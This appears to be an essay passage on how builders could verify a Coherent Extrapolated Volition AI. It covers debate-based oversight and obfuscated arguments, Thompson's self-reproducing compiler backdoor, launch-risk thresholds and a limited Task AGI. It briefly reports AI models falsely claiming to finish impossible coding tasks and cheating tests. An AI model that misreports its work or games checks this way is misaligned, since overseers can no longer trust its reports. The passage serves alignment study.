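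Self-repair therefore depends on the error being somewhere other than in the part that finds errors. Suppose each round of repair halves whatever error is left, but a fault in the error-finding part adds 0.1. If eₙ is the error after n rounds, then

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ / 2 + 0.1.

Starting from 1, the error falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and settles at 0.2, where each round adds as much error as it removes. A process that started with no error would also end up at 0.2, getting worse each round. In general, if each round keeps a fraction r of the error and adds a bias b, the error settles at b / (1 − r), provided r is less than 1.

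After ten rounds, the error would be changing by less than 0.001 a round. The builders would see that the process had almost stopped revising itself, and might conclude that it had little left to fix.

A defender of self-repair could reply that the error-finding part improves too. If the bias is always a tenth of the remaining error, instead of a fixed 0.1, each round leaves 60% of the error, and less than 1% remains after ten rounds. Yudkowsky's plan depends on something like this. Such improvement is plausible for gaps in factual knowledge, because a process that learns more also gets better at finding the gaps that remain, but it is much less plausible for the fading process, where people become worse judges of the fault as it grows.

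Yudkowsky also saw that some rules are hard to remove because they govern their own removal. If every change requires a compromise, people can only drop that requirement through another compromise. He wanted the first version to avoid such irreversible steps, which is partly why he started from humanity's collective wishes. A collective process could later give each individual their own wish, but individual processes could not rewrite the rules between them.

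### Stopping when the answers make no sense

If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely", so he says a young AI should stop when spread or muddle grows too large. The AI should also shut down in an orderly way if people's extrapolated wish is for no such machine to act for them.

This protects people from a process that knows it is lost. But the process measures its own spread and muddle, and a bug can make both look small. The average process, which fills gaps in its records with the average person's view, is an example. Suppose 60% of people favour a proposal, and the process has no record of what 40% of people think about it. If it counts all of the missing people as in favour, apparent support rises to

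0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76.

The bug makes a fairly even split look like a clear majority, so it both distorts the answer and makes the AI less likely to stop.

Builders could have a separate program measure disagreement from the raw records. That would catch the average process, because the raw records show the gaps. It would miss the fading process, where people all change in the same direction at the same rate and so don't disagree more than they should.

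### A flaw with no trace in the source

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler trick that shows how a flaw in a program can survive its own correction. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a form a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so they use the old version to make the new one. Thompson exploited this in three steps.

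1. He changed the compiler's source code so that it would recognise the login program of the Unix operating system and insert a secret password, which would let him log in as any user.
2. He added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes there.
3. He compiled the altered source once, and could then delete both changes from it.

Anyone who read the source code would now find nothing wrong with it. But whenever they recompiled it, the existing compiler would put both flaws back.

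An extrapolation process that writes its own successor could pass on a flaw in much the same way, even if nobody planted it. Suppose a bug makes the process exclude people with unusual views. Their objections to being excluded would also be left out when the process determines what successor humanity wants. The successor might then exclude them too, even if it shares no code with the original.

Wheeler (2009) points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a corrupted compiler can reproduce itself exactly, flaws included, when it recompiles its own source. It can therefore pass the natural test of checking whether the result is identical to the original compiler.

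Wheeler's remedy needs a second compiler that the tester has good reason to trust for this one job. In the simplest case, the tester uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final result should match it bit for bit. If somebody has used Thompson's trick, the two will differ, unless the trusted compiler contains the same trick. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under certain assumptions, and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted.

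Builders of CEV could adapt Wheeler's method by having an independently built process also work out the successor that humanity wants, then comparing the answers. But the method works because a programming language has a definite meaning, so two correct compilers must produce programs that behave alike. Two reasonable extrapolation processes might interpret "knew more" differently and arrive at different successors.

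Wheeler also considers Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs tend to fail together. He thinks it barely weakens his method, because two compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same elaborate sabotage by accident. Two systems could much more easily share an honest misunderstanding of human nature. Even a perfect match between compilers shows only that a program corresponds to its source code, which somebody still has to read and judge.

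### Dave, who approves of whatever produces him

Builders might require the extrapolated people to approve of the process that produced them. CEV already includes something like this, since it is supposed to extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated. If an extrapolated Fred complained that the process had misunderstood the real Fred, the process would probably be flawed.

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg objects that some possible minds would approve of any extrapolation process that produces them and reject all others. Requiring approval therefore gives such minds a large advantage.

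Suppose there are a hundred ways to extrapolate Steve. Ninety-five produce thoughtful versions of him who reject any process that favours minds like Dave, and five produce Daves. A process that chose at random would pick a Dave 5% of the time. If the builders add the requirement, the process favours Daves, so all ninety-five thoughtful versions reject it and fail the test. A Dave then represents Steve every time.

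Nobody would raise the alarm, because Steve doesn't understand the problem, Dave is delighted, and the AI has no reason to object. Cederborg considers it circular to ask what a better-informed Steve would say, because somebody would first have to define the better-informed Steve. He concludes only that nobody should rely on the requirement for safety, not that the requirement is bad.

If the process produces one result and that result objects, the builders get a useful warning with little effort. But if the process keeps searching until it finds a result that doesn't object, it selects for Daves, much as a search for the most pleasing future selects for siren worlds.

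### An AI that checks better than people

Yudkowsky's general rule is not to trust anything, including a moral principle, "until you see that it works better than you do". He therefore wants programmers to launch a Friendly AI only once it is better than they are at checking Friendly AIs.

It isn't obvious how the programmers could tell that an AI finds flaws better than they do. They could plant a hundred flaws in copies of the process, and might catch sixty themselves while the AI catches ninety. That would be good evidence about flaws like the planted ones. When the AI reports a bug nobody planted, people may be able to confirm in minutes what they would never have found. But before a launch, the report they most need to trust is that no bugs are left, and that report gives them nothing to check.

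Computer scientists have found ways for a weak judge to check a claim like this from a stronger party. In an interactive proof, the judge asks questions that a liar could answer correctly only by luck. Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend claims that two balls that look identical to you are different colours. You put the balls behind your back, decide at random whether to swap them, then show them again and ask your friend whether you did. Someone who couldn't tell the balls apart would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row. If your friend manages it, you can be confident that the colours differ, even though you can't see the difference yourself.

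*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version with two AIs, each trying only to win. They take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

One of their examples is about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many of them are below 50 and how many are in the rest. The true counts are 15 and 10, so she must lie about at least one half to reach 26. Perhaps she says 15 and 11. Bob points to the second half, and she has to divide that count in the same way. After seven steps she is defending a claim about a single number, and might have to say that 99 is prime. The judge only needs to notice that 99 is 9 × 11. For the primes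 below a trillion, about forty steps would be enough.

Irving and colleagues show that if the debaters are perfect, a judge who can do only a modest amount of work can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class includes roughly everything a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

The judge also has little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation done by a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If the circuit has 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, Bob needs 20 bits to identify the gate. The judge reads those 20 bits plus the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

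Debate would work well for finding the sign error in the muddle process. Alice claims that the code matches its specification, Bob points to the line with the wrong sign, and the judge can decide who is right without knowing what humanity wants.

### What the guarantees assume

The original theory assumed that the honest debater could do unlimited calculation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest AI can win with a feasible amount of calculation, even if its opponent can do exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could judge, instead of going straight to the disputed step.

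If debaters don't write everything out, a dishonest one can hide an error. Alice might break a false claim into a thousand difficult subclaims, so that Bob knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it appeared in early debate experiments without anyone designing it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the mistake. Alice then has to identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

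This makes some true arguments unwinnable. Suppose a conclusion requires a hundred independent subclaims to be true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely, and Alice may be unable to show that 99% is too low. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, where small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of unstable arguments anyway, which seems right. But an extrapolation through fifty years of someone's changes of mind could easily be unstable, and the debate would then reject it even if it was correct.

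Experiments have given debate some support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

But this benefit may depend on the debaters having something to quote. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) notes that debate had improved accuracy in several experiments where the debaters had more information than the judge, but not in experiments where they had little or no such advantage. AIs debating CEV could quote from a brain scan or a line of code, but not from humanity's extrapolated wishes, because no document contains them.

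### Where a debate about values ends

A debate ends when it reaches a question that the judge can answer alone, and its guarantees depend on the judge answering correctly. If two AIs debate whether Fred wants box B, they might end at whether he wants the diamond, which is easy to answer. A debate about whether fifty years of reflection improved him might end at whether giving up his friends made him wiser. The judge can give an answer, but the debate then shows only what follows from the judge's opinion.

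Irving and colleagues noted this problem in 2018. They wrote that someone could easily believe debate works for telling a picture of a cat from one of a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because people may not let an argument change a mistaken moral feeling. They suggested testing debate on questions where people are prone to bias, to see whether longer debates reduce that bias.

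Buhl and colleagues set out how a company might argue that an AI trained by debate is safe to use for research. They exclude questions that involve value judgements and assume that a few mistakes do little damage. Even under those conditions, they don't think anyone can make a strong case yet. CEV is a harder case because it consists largely of value judgements and its builders may get to launch it only once.

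The judge doesn't have to be right about everything. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a judge who is wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 1%, without anyone knowing which ones. It proposes letting Bob overrule the judge's answers to any 1% of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that works whichever answers he overrules.

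A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions with no known answers. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of experts spend longer on some of the questions. Another was to raise the allowed error rate until the AI stops being useful, then lower it a little, though the person who suggested this admitted it "isn't amazing".

A second objection in the comments may be more serious for CEV. The questions that bear on one topic could make up far less than 1% of the total. If the topic is how to treat conscious computer programs, Bob could overrule every relevant answer and leave Alice with none to use in her argument. The method would be safe in that she couldn't win with a false argument, but it would leave many of the most important questions unanswered.

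### How good AI is at philosophy

A sufficiently good AI philosopher might not need a human judge with the right opinions, but it is hard to know whether an AI is that good. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about this problem on LessWrong, suggests that philosophy may be a slow, general-purpose way of working on problems that nobody has found a special method for. Mathematicians can settle a dispute with a proof, and scientists can often settle one with an experiment. Philosophers tend to keep arguing, so it is hard to tell whether an AI trained on their arguments has learned to find the truth or just to defend a position.

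Recent progress in AI may widen this gap. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP is clearly a success on a verifiable task, while deciding what "had grown up farther together" should mean is a very open-ended one. By Yudkowsky's rule, the builders could lack a good reason to let an AI check their definitions even if they had excellent reasons to let it check their proofs.

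*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why training may not close the gap. It discusses AI doing AI safety research, where some tasks have no clear standard of success and people's judgements are systematically wrong. If developers train an AI on those judgements, it learns to produce work that people approve of, and the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that people don't notice. An AI can also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers may not think to look for them.

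Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave AI models impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task 29% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. These models are no longer the latest, and people can catch this sort of cheating fairly easily. But if humanity's extrapolated wishes contain no answer on some point, an AI that has to report one also faces an impossible task, and nobody can check its answer by running it, as they can with code.

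Joe Carlsmith has written about what it would take to build AIs that do "human-like philosophy", which means extending our concepts to unfamiliar situations in ways we would endorse on reflection. An AI could perfectly predict what human philosophers would conclude and still reason quite differently when deciding for itself, so the ability to predict is not enough. CEV needs both the predictions and the right standard for which changes of mind are improvements.

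There is some reason for optimism, because a philosophical mistake, like a bug in a program, can be much easier to recognise than to find. Cederborg's objection to the parliament is short and convinced Yudkowsky, but people had overlooked the flaw for years. Builders could train an AI only on text from before the objection was published, show it the proposal and see whether it finds the flaw. An AI that found many such flaws would be a valuable assistant, but the test would only cover mistakes that people can recognise once somebody points them out.

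Asking an AI for more help than this carries its own risk. Cederborg and Chi point out in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that an AI told to help us achieve "what we want" needs some way to handle people who disagree, including about how to handle disagreement. If its developers have built in the parliament's bargaining rule, the AI may steer the search for a better goal towards what that rule favours. The developers would then have partly chosen the goal before the search began.

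### Who checks the checker

If an AI checks the extrapolation process, someone has to check that AI, and using another AI to do so only moves the problem. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI supplies the evidence that the next is safe, beginning with one that people have checked themselves. If each of these judgements has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 90% for ten judgements and 61% for fifty. Successive generations probably won't make independent mistakes, because developers train them in similar ways on similar data. A blind spot in the first could therefore pass through the whole series undetected, even if every AI reported honestly.

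The regress does no harm if each checker is much simpler than what it checks. A program that verifies proofs can be small enough for a few people to read in full, even if the proofs are millions of steps long. A debate about prime numbers ends with one small multiplication. Each step makes the remaining job easier, but even these checks don't give absolute certainty, since Thompson warns that someone could hide a flaw like his in the hardware.

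A checker for CEV isn't obviously easier to check than the CEV process itself, because it may need to understand people about as well as the process does to tell whether the process has correctly worked out what they would want.

People can still find deep mistakes in one another's work. In the July 2026 version of their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of a stable argument used the wrong kind of probability. Three of its authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. A theorem depended on the faulty definition, so they could check its proof and see that it failed, but a faulty definition of "knew more" might not cause any proof to fail.

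## How much doubt is compatible with switching the AI on

Builders who have tested, proved and debated everything they can will still have some doubt. According to step 5 of the argument, they should not switch the AI on without justified confidence that the process is correct. How much confidence they need depends on how bad a flawed process would be and what would happen if they didn't switch it on.

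### The epsilon argument

TheOtherDave guessed that CEV's supporters demand perfection because a perfect Friendly AI would be so valuable that a flaw could cause a huge loss even if it removed only a tiny fraction of that value.

Suppose a perfect future would be worth a billion times as much as the world today, and a flaw would destroy 0.1% of that value. That would be a terrible loss, equal to a million of today's worlds. But the flawed future would still be worth 999 million of today's worlds, compared with one if the builders refused to launch.

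The epsilon argument compares a flawed launch with a perfect one, but builders deciding whether to launch at all have to compare a flawed launch with not launching. The argument is still a good reason to wait when waiting adds little risk. If another year's work would remove the flaw, and the delay adds less than a 0.1% chance of losing everything, the builders should wait.

It would be much more worrying if a tiny error in the process could cost most of V.

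### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals come close to the intended ones but differ in a way that matters. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that some near misses would lose nearly everything. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had.

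Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission could be this bad, not that every omission would be. How bad an omission is depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose ten things matter, and each gets a score from 0 to 1. If the value of the future is the average of the scores, a future that scores 0 on one and 1 on the rest has a value of 0.9. If it is the product, that future has a value of 0, while one that scores 0.99 on all ten has a value of about 0.9. In the second case, builders can tolerate small inaccuracies but can't leave out any of the ten.

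CEV offers some protection against leaving out a value such as boredom, because it takes its values from people instead of a programmer's list. But it could still lose a value while modelling those people. If the simulated people never got bored, they would see nothing wrong with a future that repeated one perfect afternoon forever.

One critic on LessWrong replied that almost any goal-directed machine would develop boredom, since a machine that gets stuck repeating itself achieves little. Yudkowsky had already argued that an efficient machine explores until it finds a good option and then mostly repeats it, whereas people want novelty for its own sake. His answer seems right about a paperclip factory, which gains nothing from variety once it has a good design.

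Joe Carlsmith is unsure, more broadly, how hard an AI must pursue slightly wrong values before the results are terrible, and he would like more rigorous work on when values are fragile. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty might behave much like an honest one in ordinary circumstances, and differ badly only when it took that idea to extremes. That possibility shouldn't reassure CEV's builders much, because they would be giving the AI enough power to determine humanity's future.

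TheOtherDave's epsilon argument alludes to one of Yudkowsky's short stories, in which a near miss leaves people "vomiting happily on the sands of Mars". An AI's maker tells it to make people happy and gives it 107 precautions. The AI decides that men and women can't make one another as happy as possible, so it moves all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and creates ideal partners for both. Nobody will age, and nobody can kill anyone. The AI knows exactly how people would wish it had been programmed, but its maker didn't program it to care. One precaution makes it shut down once 90% of humanity has asked it to die. It soon shuts down, but everyone stays where it put them.

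So many readers called this world good enough, or an amazing improvement, that Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He suspected they were being contrary, but someone who is dying, or whose child is dying, could sincerely prefer that world to ours. If those readers are right, an AI can fail to carry out CEV and still be better than no AI.

### The launch threshold

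Let not launching be worth 0, a correct process +1 and a flawed one −L. If p is the chance that the process is correct, launching is worth

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L).

| How bad failure is (L) | Launch only if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

Equivalently, builders with confidence p should launch only if L is less than p / (1 − p). In the earlier example with a Last Judge, a design that passed had a 64% chance of being correct, so launching it would make sense only if failure were less than 1.8 times as bad as success was good. A design that passed two independent judges had a 97% chance of being correct, which would justify a launch for any L up to about 32, but not for an L of 100.

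The value of L for human extinction depends on how well people would do without the AI. If they would eventually achieve half of what a correct CEV could give them, success would add as much as extinction would subtract, so L is 1. If they would achieve only a tenth, success would add 0.9 and extinction would subtract 0.1, so a 10% chance of success would be enough. By this formula, people who expect humanity to do badly without the AI should be more willing to gamble. Many people would want better odds than the formula requires before risking everyone's life, so it is better to treat the threshold as a minimum.

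Near misses complicate the calculation because some count as gains and others as losses. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the process is correct, a 15% chance of a near miss and a 5% chance of disaster. If the near miss would be half as good as success, launching is worthwhile for any L below 17.5. If it would be as bad as the disaster, L has to be below 4.

Some near misses could be worse than extinction. An AI built only to make paperclips would probably not keep anyone alive, but one with nearly human values might keep people alive in a world they hate. Commenters on LessWrong have argued that trying to build a Friendly AI could make such outcomes more likely. One of them thought the easiest way to build an evil AI would be to attempt a Friendly one and make a sign error.

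The crudest version of that mistake, reversing every wish, should be easy to catch because the process would immediately fail the test with Fred's diamond. A process that reversed only a rare kind of wish might pass, and L could still be very large for the people who had that wish.

### When waiting has risks of its own

Not launching is worth 0 only if nothing else important happens in the meantime. If not launching is worth w instead, the threshold becomes (w + L) / (1 + L).

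Suppose the builders think there is a 50% chance that someone else will launch a flawed AI if they don't, so that w is −L/2. This halves the threshold, from 50% to 25% when L is 1, and from 99% to 49.5% when L is 100. Reasonable people could then launch a process they thought was probably flawed. By the same reasoning, TheOtherDave was willing to accept an AI that served only Yudkowsky if nothing better was likely to arrive in time.

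This reasoning is dangerous when more than one team uses it. Suppose L is 1 and each of two teams has a 30% chance of success. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will launch a flawed AI, both are above the 25% threshold, so by this reasoning both should launch, even though both would be better off if neither did.

Waiting can also help. Suppose the builders have a 90% chance of success now and would have a 99% chance after ten more years of work, but there is a chance r that some equally bad disaster happens first. If they wait, their overall chance of success is (1 − r) × 99%, so they should wait if r is less than about 9%. This threshold doesn't depend on L, because each plan ends in either success or an equally bad failure, but L still affects whether they should launch at all.

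The calculation leaves out the deaths that a working AI might have prevented during those ten years. Those deaths would be a serious loss, but a small one compared with losing every future generation.

Nobody has reliable figures for p, L or r. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this to the situation of the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. People who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough and disputed estimates. Builders who refused to estimate the risk would still have to either switch the AI on or leave it off.

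### When the safety argument may be wrong

Builders might present an argument that the chance of failure is only one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should accept such a figure as it stands. The argument gives the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it may not be. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. Then

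P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the builders' argument is unsound, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so the builders would gain almost nothing by improving their estimate from one in a million to one in a billion. They would gain much more by having someone look for a mistake in the argument.

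Unsound arguments are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. The flaw in the parliament's bargaining rule went unnoticed for about seven years, which suggests that more than 1% of arguments about CEV are unsound.

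Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes, but they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected reactions involving lithium-7. For CEV, a false idea of what a human mind is would be an error of theory, a scan that missed one of Fred's beliefs would be an error in the model, and the sign error would be a mistake in calculation. A proof that the code matches its specification would address only errors of calculation.

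Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. An influential analysis put the chance that one collider would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. When the collider had been running for five years, researchers found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

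The corrected estimate was even lower, so the gap was harmless. A gap in the argument for a CEV process probably would not be. A collider with a faulty safety argument is still likely to be safe, because most experiments don't destroy the planet. But most programs don't compute CEV, so a process with a faulty correctness argument is likely to be computing something else. If failure is 90% likely when the argument is unsound, a 1% chance of unsoundness gives a total failure probability of about 0.9%. That would barely meet the 99% threshold for an L of 100, and a 2% chance of unsoundness would not meet it.

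When the stated risk is one in a million, almost any correction to the argument behind it will raise the estimate, whereas doubt about a middling estimate could move it either way. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar point about courts. One physicist put the probability that a collider would produce a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge shouldn't give much weight to so small a number, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater.

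Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They don't cancel for an extrapolation process, because a flawed one could plausibly cause a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that worries about very small probabilities have little relevance to AI, where the claimed chances of disaster are far from tiny.

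Builders can never remove all doubt, but they can reduce it with independent arguments. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used several. Physicists expected any tiny black hole the collider made to evaporate. If that was wrong, they had reasons to think the black hole couldn't lose its electric charge. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A case for CEV could similarly combine a proof, a Last Judge and a record of successful predictions, provided they didn't all depend on the same idea of what people are like.

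### Karnofsky's 90%

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied a much harsher standard to the Singularity Institute's plans. He supposed that the institute had a powerful AI, a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check that argument. He still put the chance of a result as bad as an unfriendly AI's above 90%.

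Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He cited Wei Dai's comparison with cryptographers, who still make mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. He also argued that the AI might have a faulty model of the world that caused no trouble until the AI had already changed its surroundings. His underlying intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and he saw the launch as "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" with no experiments beforehand.

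With a 90% chance of failure, launching would be justified under the launch threshold only if success were at least nine times as good as failure was bad.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky agreed that most goals that look plausible at first would lead an AI to kill everyone, even if its builders could prove that it would keep those goals. But he thought the problem was finite, because the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, and people want a limited number of things. CEV was also meant to detect some of its own errors. Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could be so sure that 100 capable people would miss something, if his estimate already allowed for all this.

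Karnofsky didn't need to know what they would miss, just as someone can expect a new million-line program to contain bugs without being able to name one. A commenter pointed out that hackers had recently broken into Chrome by chaining 14 bugs, and that Chrome doesn't even rewrite itself. But Chrome's developers can tolerate bugs that nobody has exploited yet, so their record may not show what a team would achieve if it could tolerate none.

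Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong. He concedes much of Karnofsky's case here, because a final launch doesn't allow the feedback that comes from guessing wrong without a penalty.

Karnofsky's alternative was a "tool" that works like Google Maps, showing people a plan and leaving them to decide whether to follow it. He proposed that programmers have the tool print its plan and answer questions, adjust the tool until the plan looked safe, and then carry out the plan by other means. They would automate more of the work only after this process had gone well many times.

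This would provide real feedback on modest plans. But adjusting a program until its plans look safe also selects for plans that only look safe. The same would happen if builders kept revising CEV to please a judge. Yudkowsky added that even a machine that only gives advice can do harm. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

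A defender of the institute replied instead that trying to build a Friendly AI is dangerous but not trying is worse, because somebody would almost certainly build an unfriendly one. This is a claim about w, the value of not launching. If the defender is right, even a 10% chance of success is worth taking. Karnofsky doubted that those were the only options, because he thought others might develop safer methods as the technology advanced.

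### A limited AI first

Yudkowsky always left room for stopping before the launch. Arbital defends stopping if the project's contributors, suitably extrapolated, have voted against both the result for humanity as a whole and the fallback. On this view, fairness doesn't require the builders to launch the fallback anyway, because it doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

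Another advantage of stopping is that people can change their minds later. But stopping protects them only if nobody else launches something worse. This is one reason Yudkowsky later proposed building a limited Task AGI first and CEV second.

Arbital explains that CEV would be a very hard place to start because a CEV machine would have an open-ended mission and act without supervision, which makes any AI harder to keep safe. Its goal also refers back to itself, since people's extrapolated wishes partly determine how to extrapolate them. The Task AGI would only have to perform some relatively simple "pivotal act", such as preventing anyone from launching a dangerous rival. Everyone would agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards.

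Building a limited AI first and attempting CEV later requires two successes, but each could be much more likely than getting CEV right on the first try. Suppose CEV has a 10% chance of success on the first try, while a limited AI has a 60% chance and CEV has a 90% chance once there is time to prepare. The two-stage plan then has a 54% chance of success. If failure at either stage would be as bad as success is good, the plan is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 50%, so 54% is just enough.

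A limited AI may be able to tolerate more mistakes. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values could lead to a nearly worthless future if an AI pursued them with enough power over the long term. But an AI that follows instructions needs to refuse opportunities to seize power, at least in the situations it actually encounters, rather than have exactly the right values. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though it misclassifies some strange pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

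This isn't a guarantee either. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. He has said that he expects the first builders of superintelligence to fail even at something like copying a strawberry cell by cell without causing a disaster, and that they have no room for a luxury like CEV.

Carlsmith also doubts that people should want to hand control to a perfectly benevolent AI, or that they will eventually have to. He would rather people got superintelligent advice and kept making the decisions themselves. Someone who agrees could be certain that a CEV process was correct and still not launch it.

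### Time that runs out

Postponing CEV helps only if people use the extra time to find its flaws. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* argues that they may not get enough time. A limited AI could stop outside rivals, but it wouldn't stop the people who control it from hurrying one another.

Suppose a coalition of governments, normally hostile to each other, controls the limited AI and can use it only by consensus. An election is coming in one of the countries, and the others fear that the new government will leave. They know that launching an AI with the best goal proposed so far is risky, but they think letting the coalition collapse is riskier. If a worldwide electorate controlled the limited AI instead, a majority that saw its support shrinking might launch while it still had the votes. The limited AI couldn't forbid a bad launch unless somebody first told it which goals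 are bad.

Controlling the limited AI safely could encourage its makers to launch a more powerful, independent one. If they had found a way to keep the limited AI open to correction, they might expect the method to work on the more powerful AI too. They would then launch it believing, perhaps wrongly, that they could still fix it.

Cederborg also considers a world in which politics is not the problem. Every country is a stable democracy, politicians are honest, and the limited AI has ended disease, violence and poverty. People would turn to the remaining problems, such as addiction, bullying and abusive relationships. The limited AI couldn't settle these, since thoughtful people disagree about what counts as addiction and what anyone should do about it. Well-meaning politicians could truthfully say that this suffering would continue until somebody launched an AI with a goal of its own. If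 nobody had found a fault in a proposed goal after years of analysis, most people might not want to wait any longer.

This means that the chance of success after a delay may be well below the 90% in the example above, though it doesn't make launching CEV first a better choice, since people would then have had even less time to examine it. If that chance were 15%, the two-stage plan would succeed only 9% of the time, slightly less often than launching CEV at once.

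Cederborg and Chi conclude that people should look for flaws in proposed goals now, before there is any limited AI to give them more time. Leaders in a hurry might ignore a general warning that the question is difficult. A specific account of how their chosen goal leads to disaster would be harder to ignore, but someone must have found the flaw by then.
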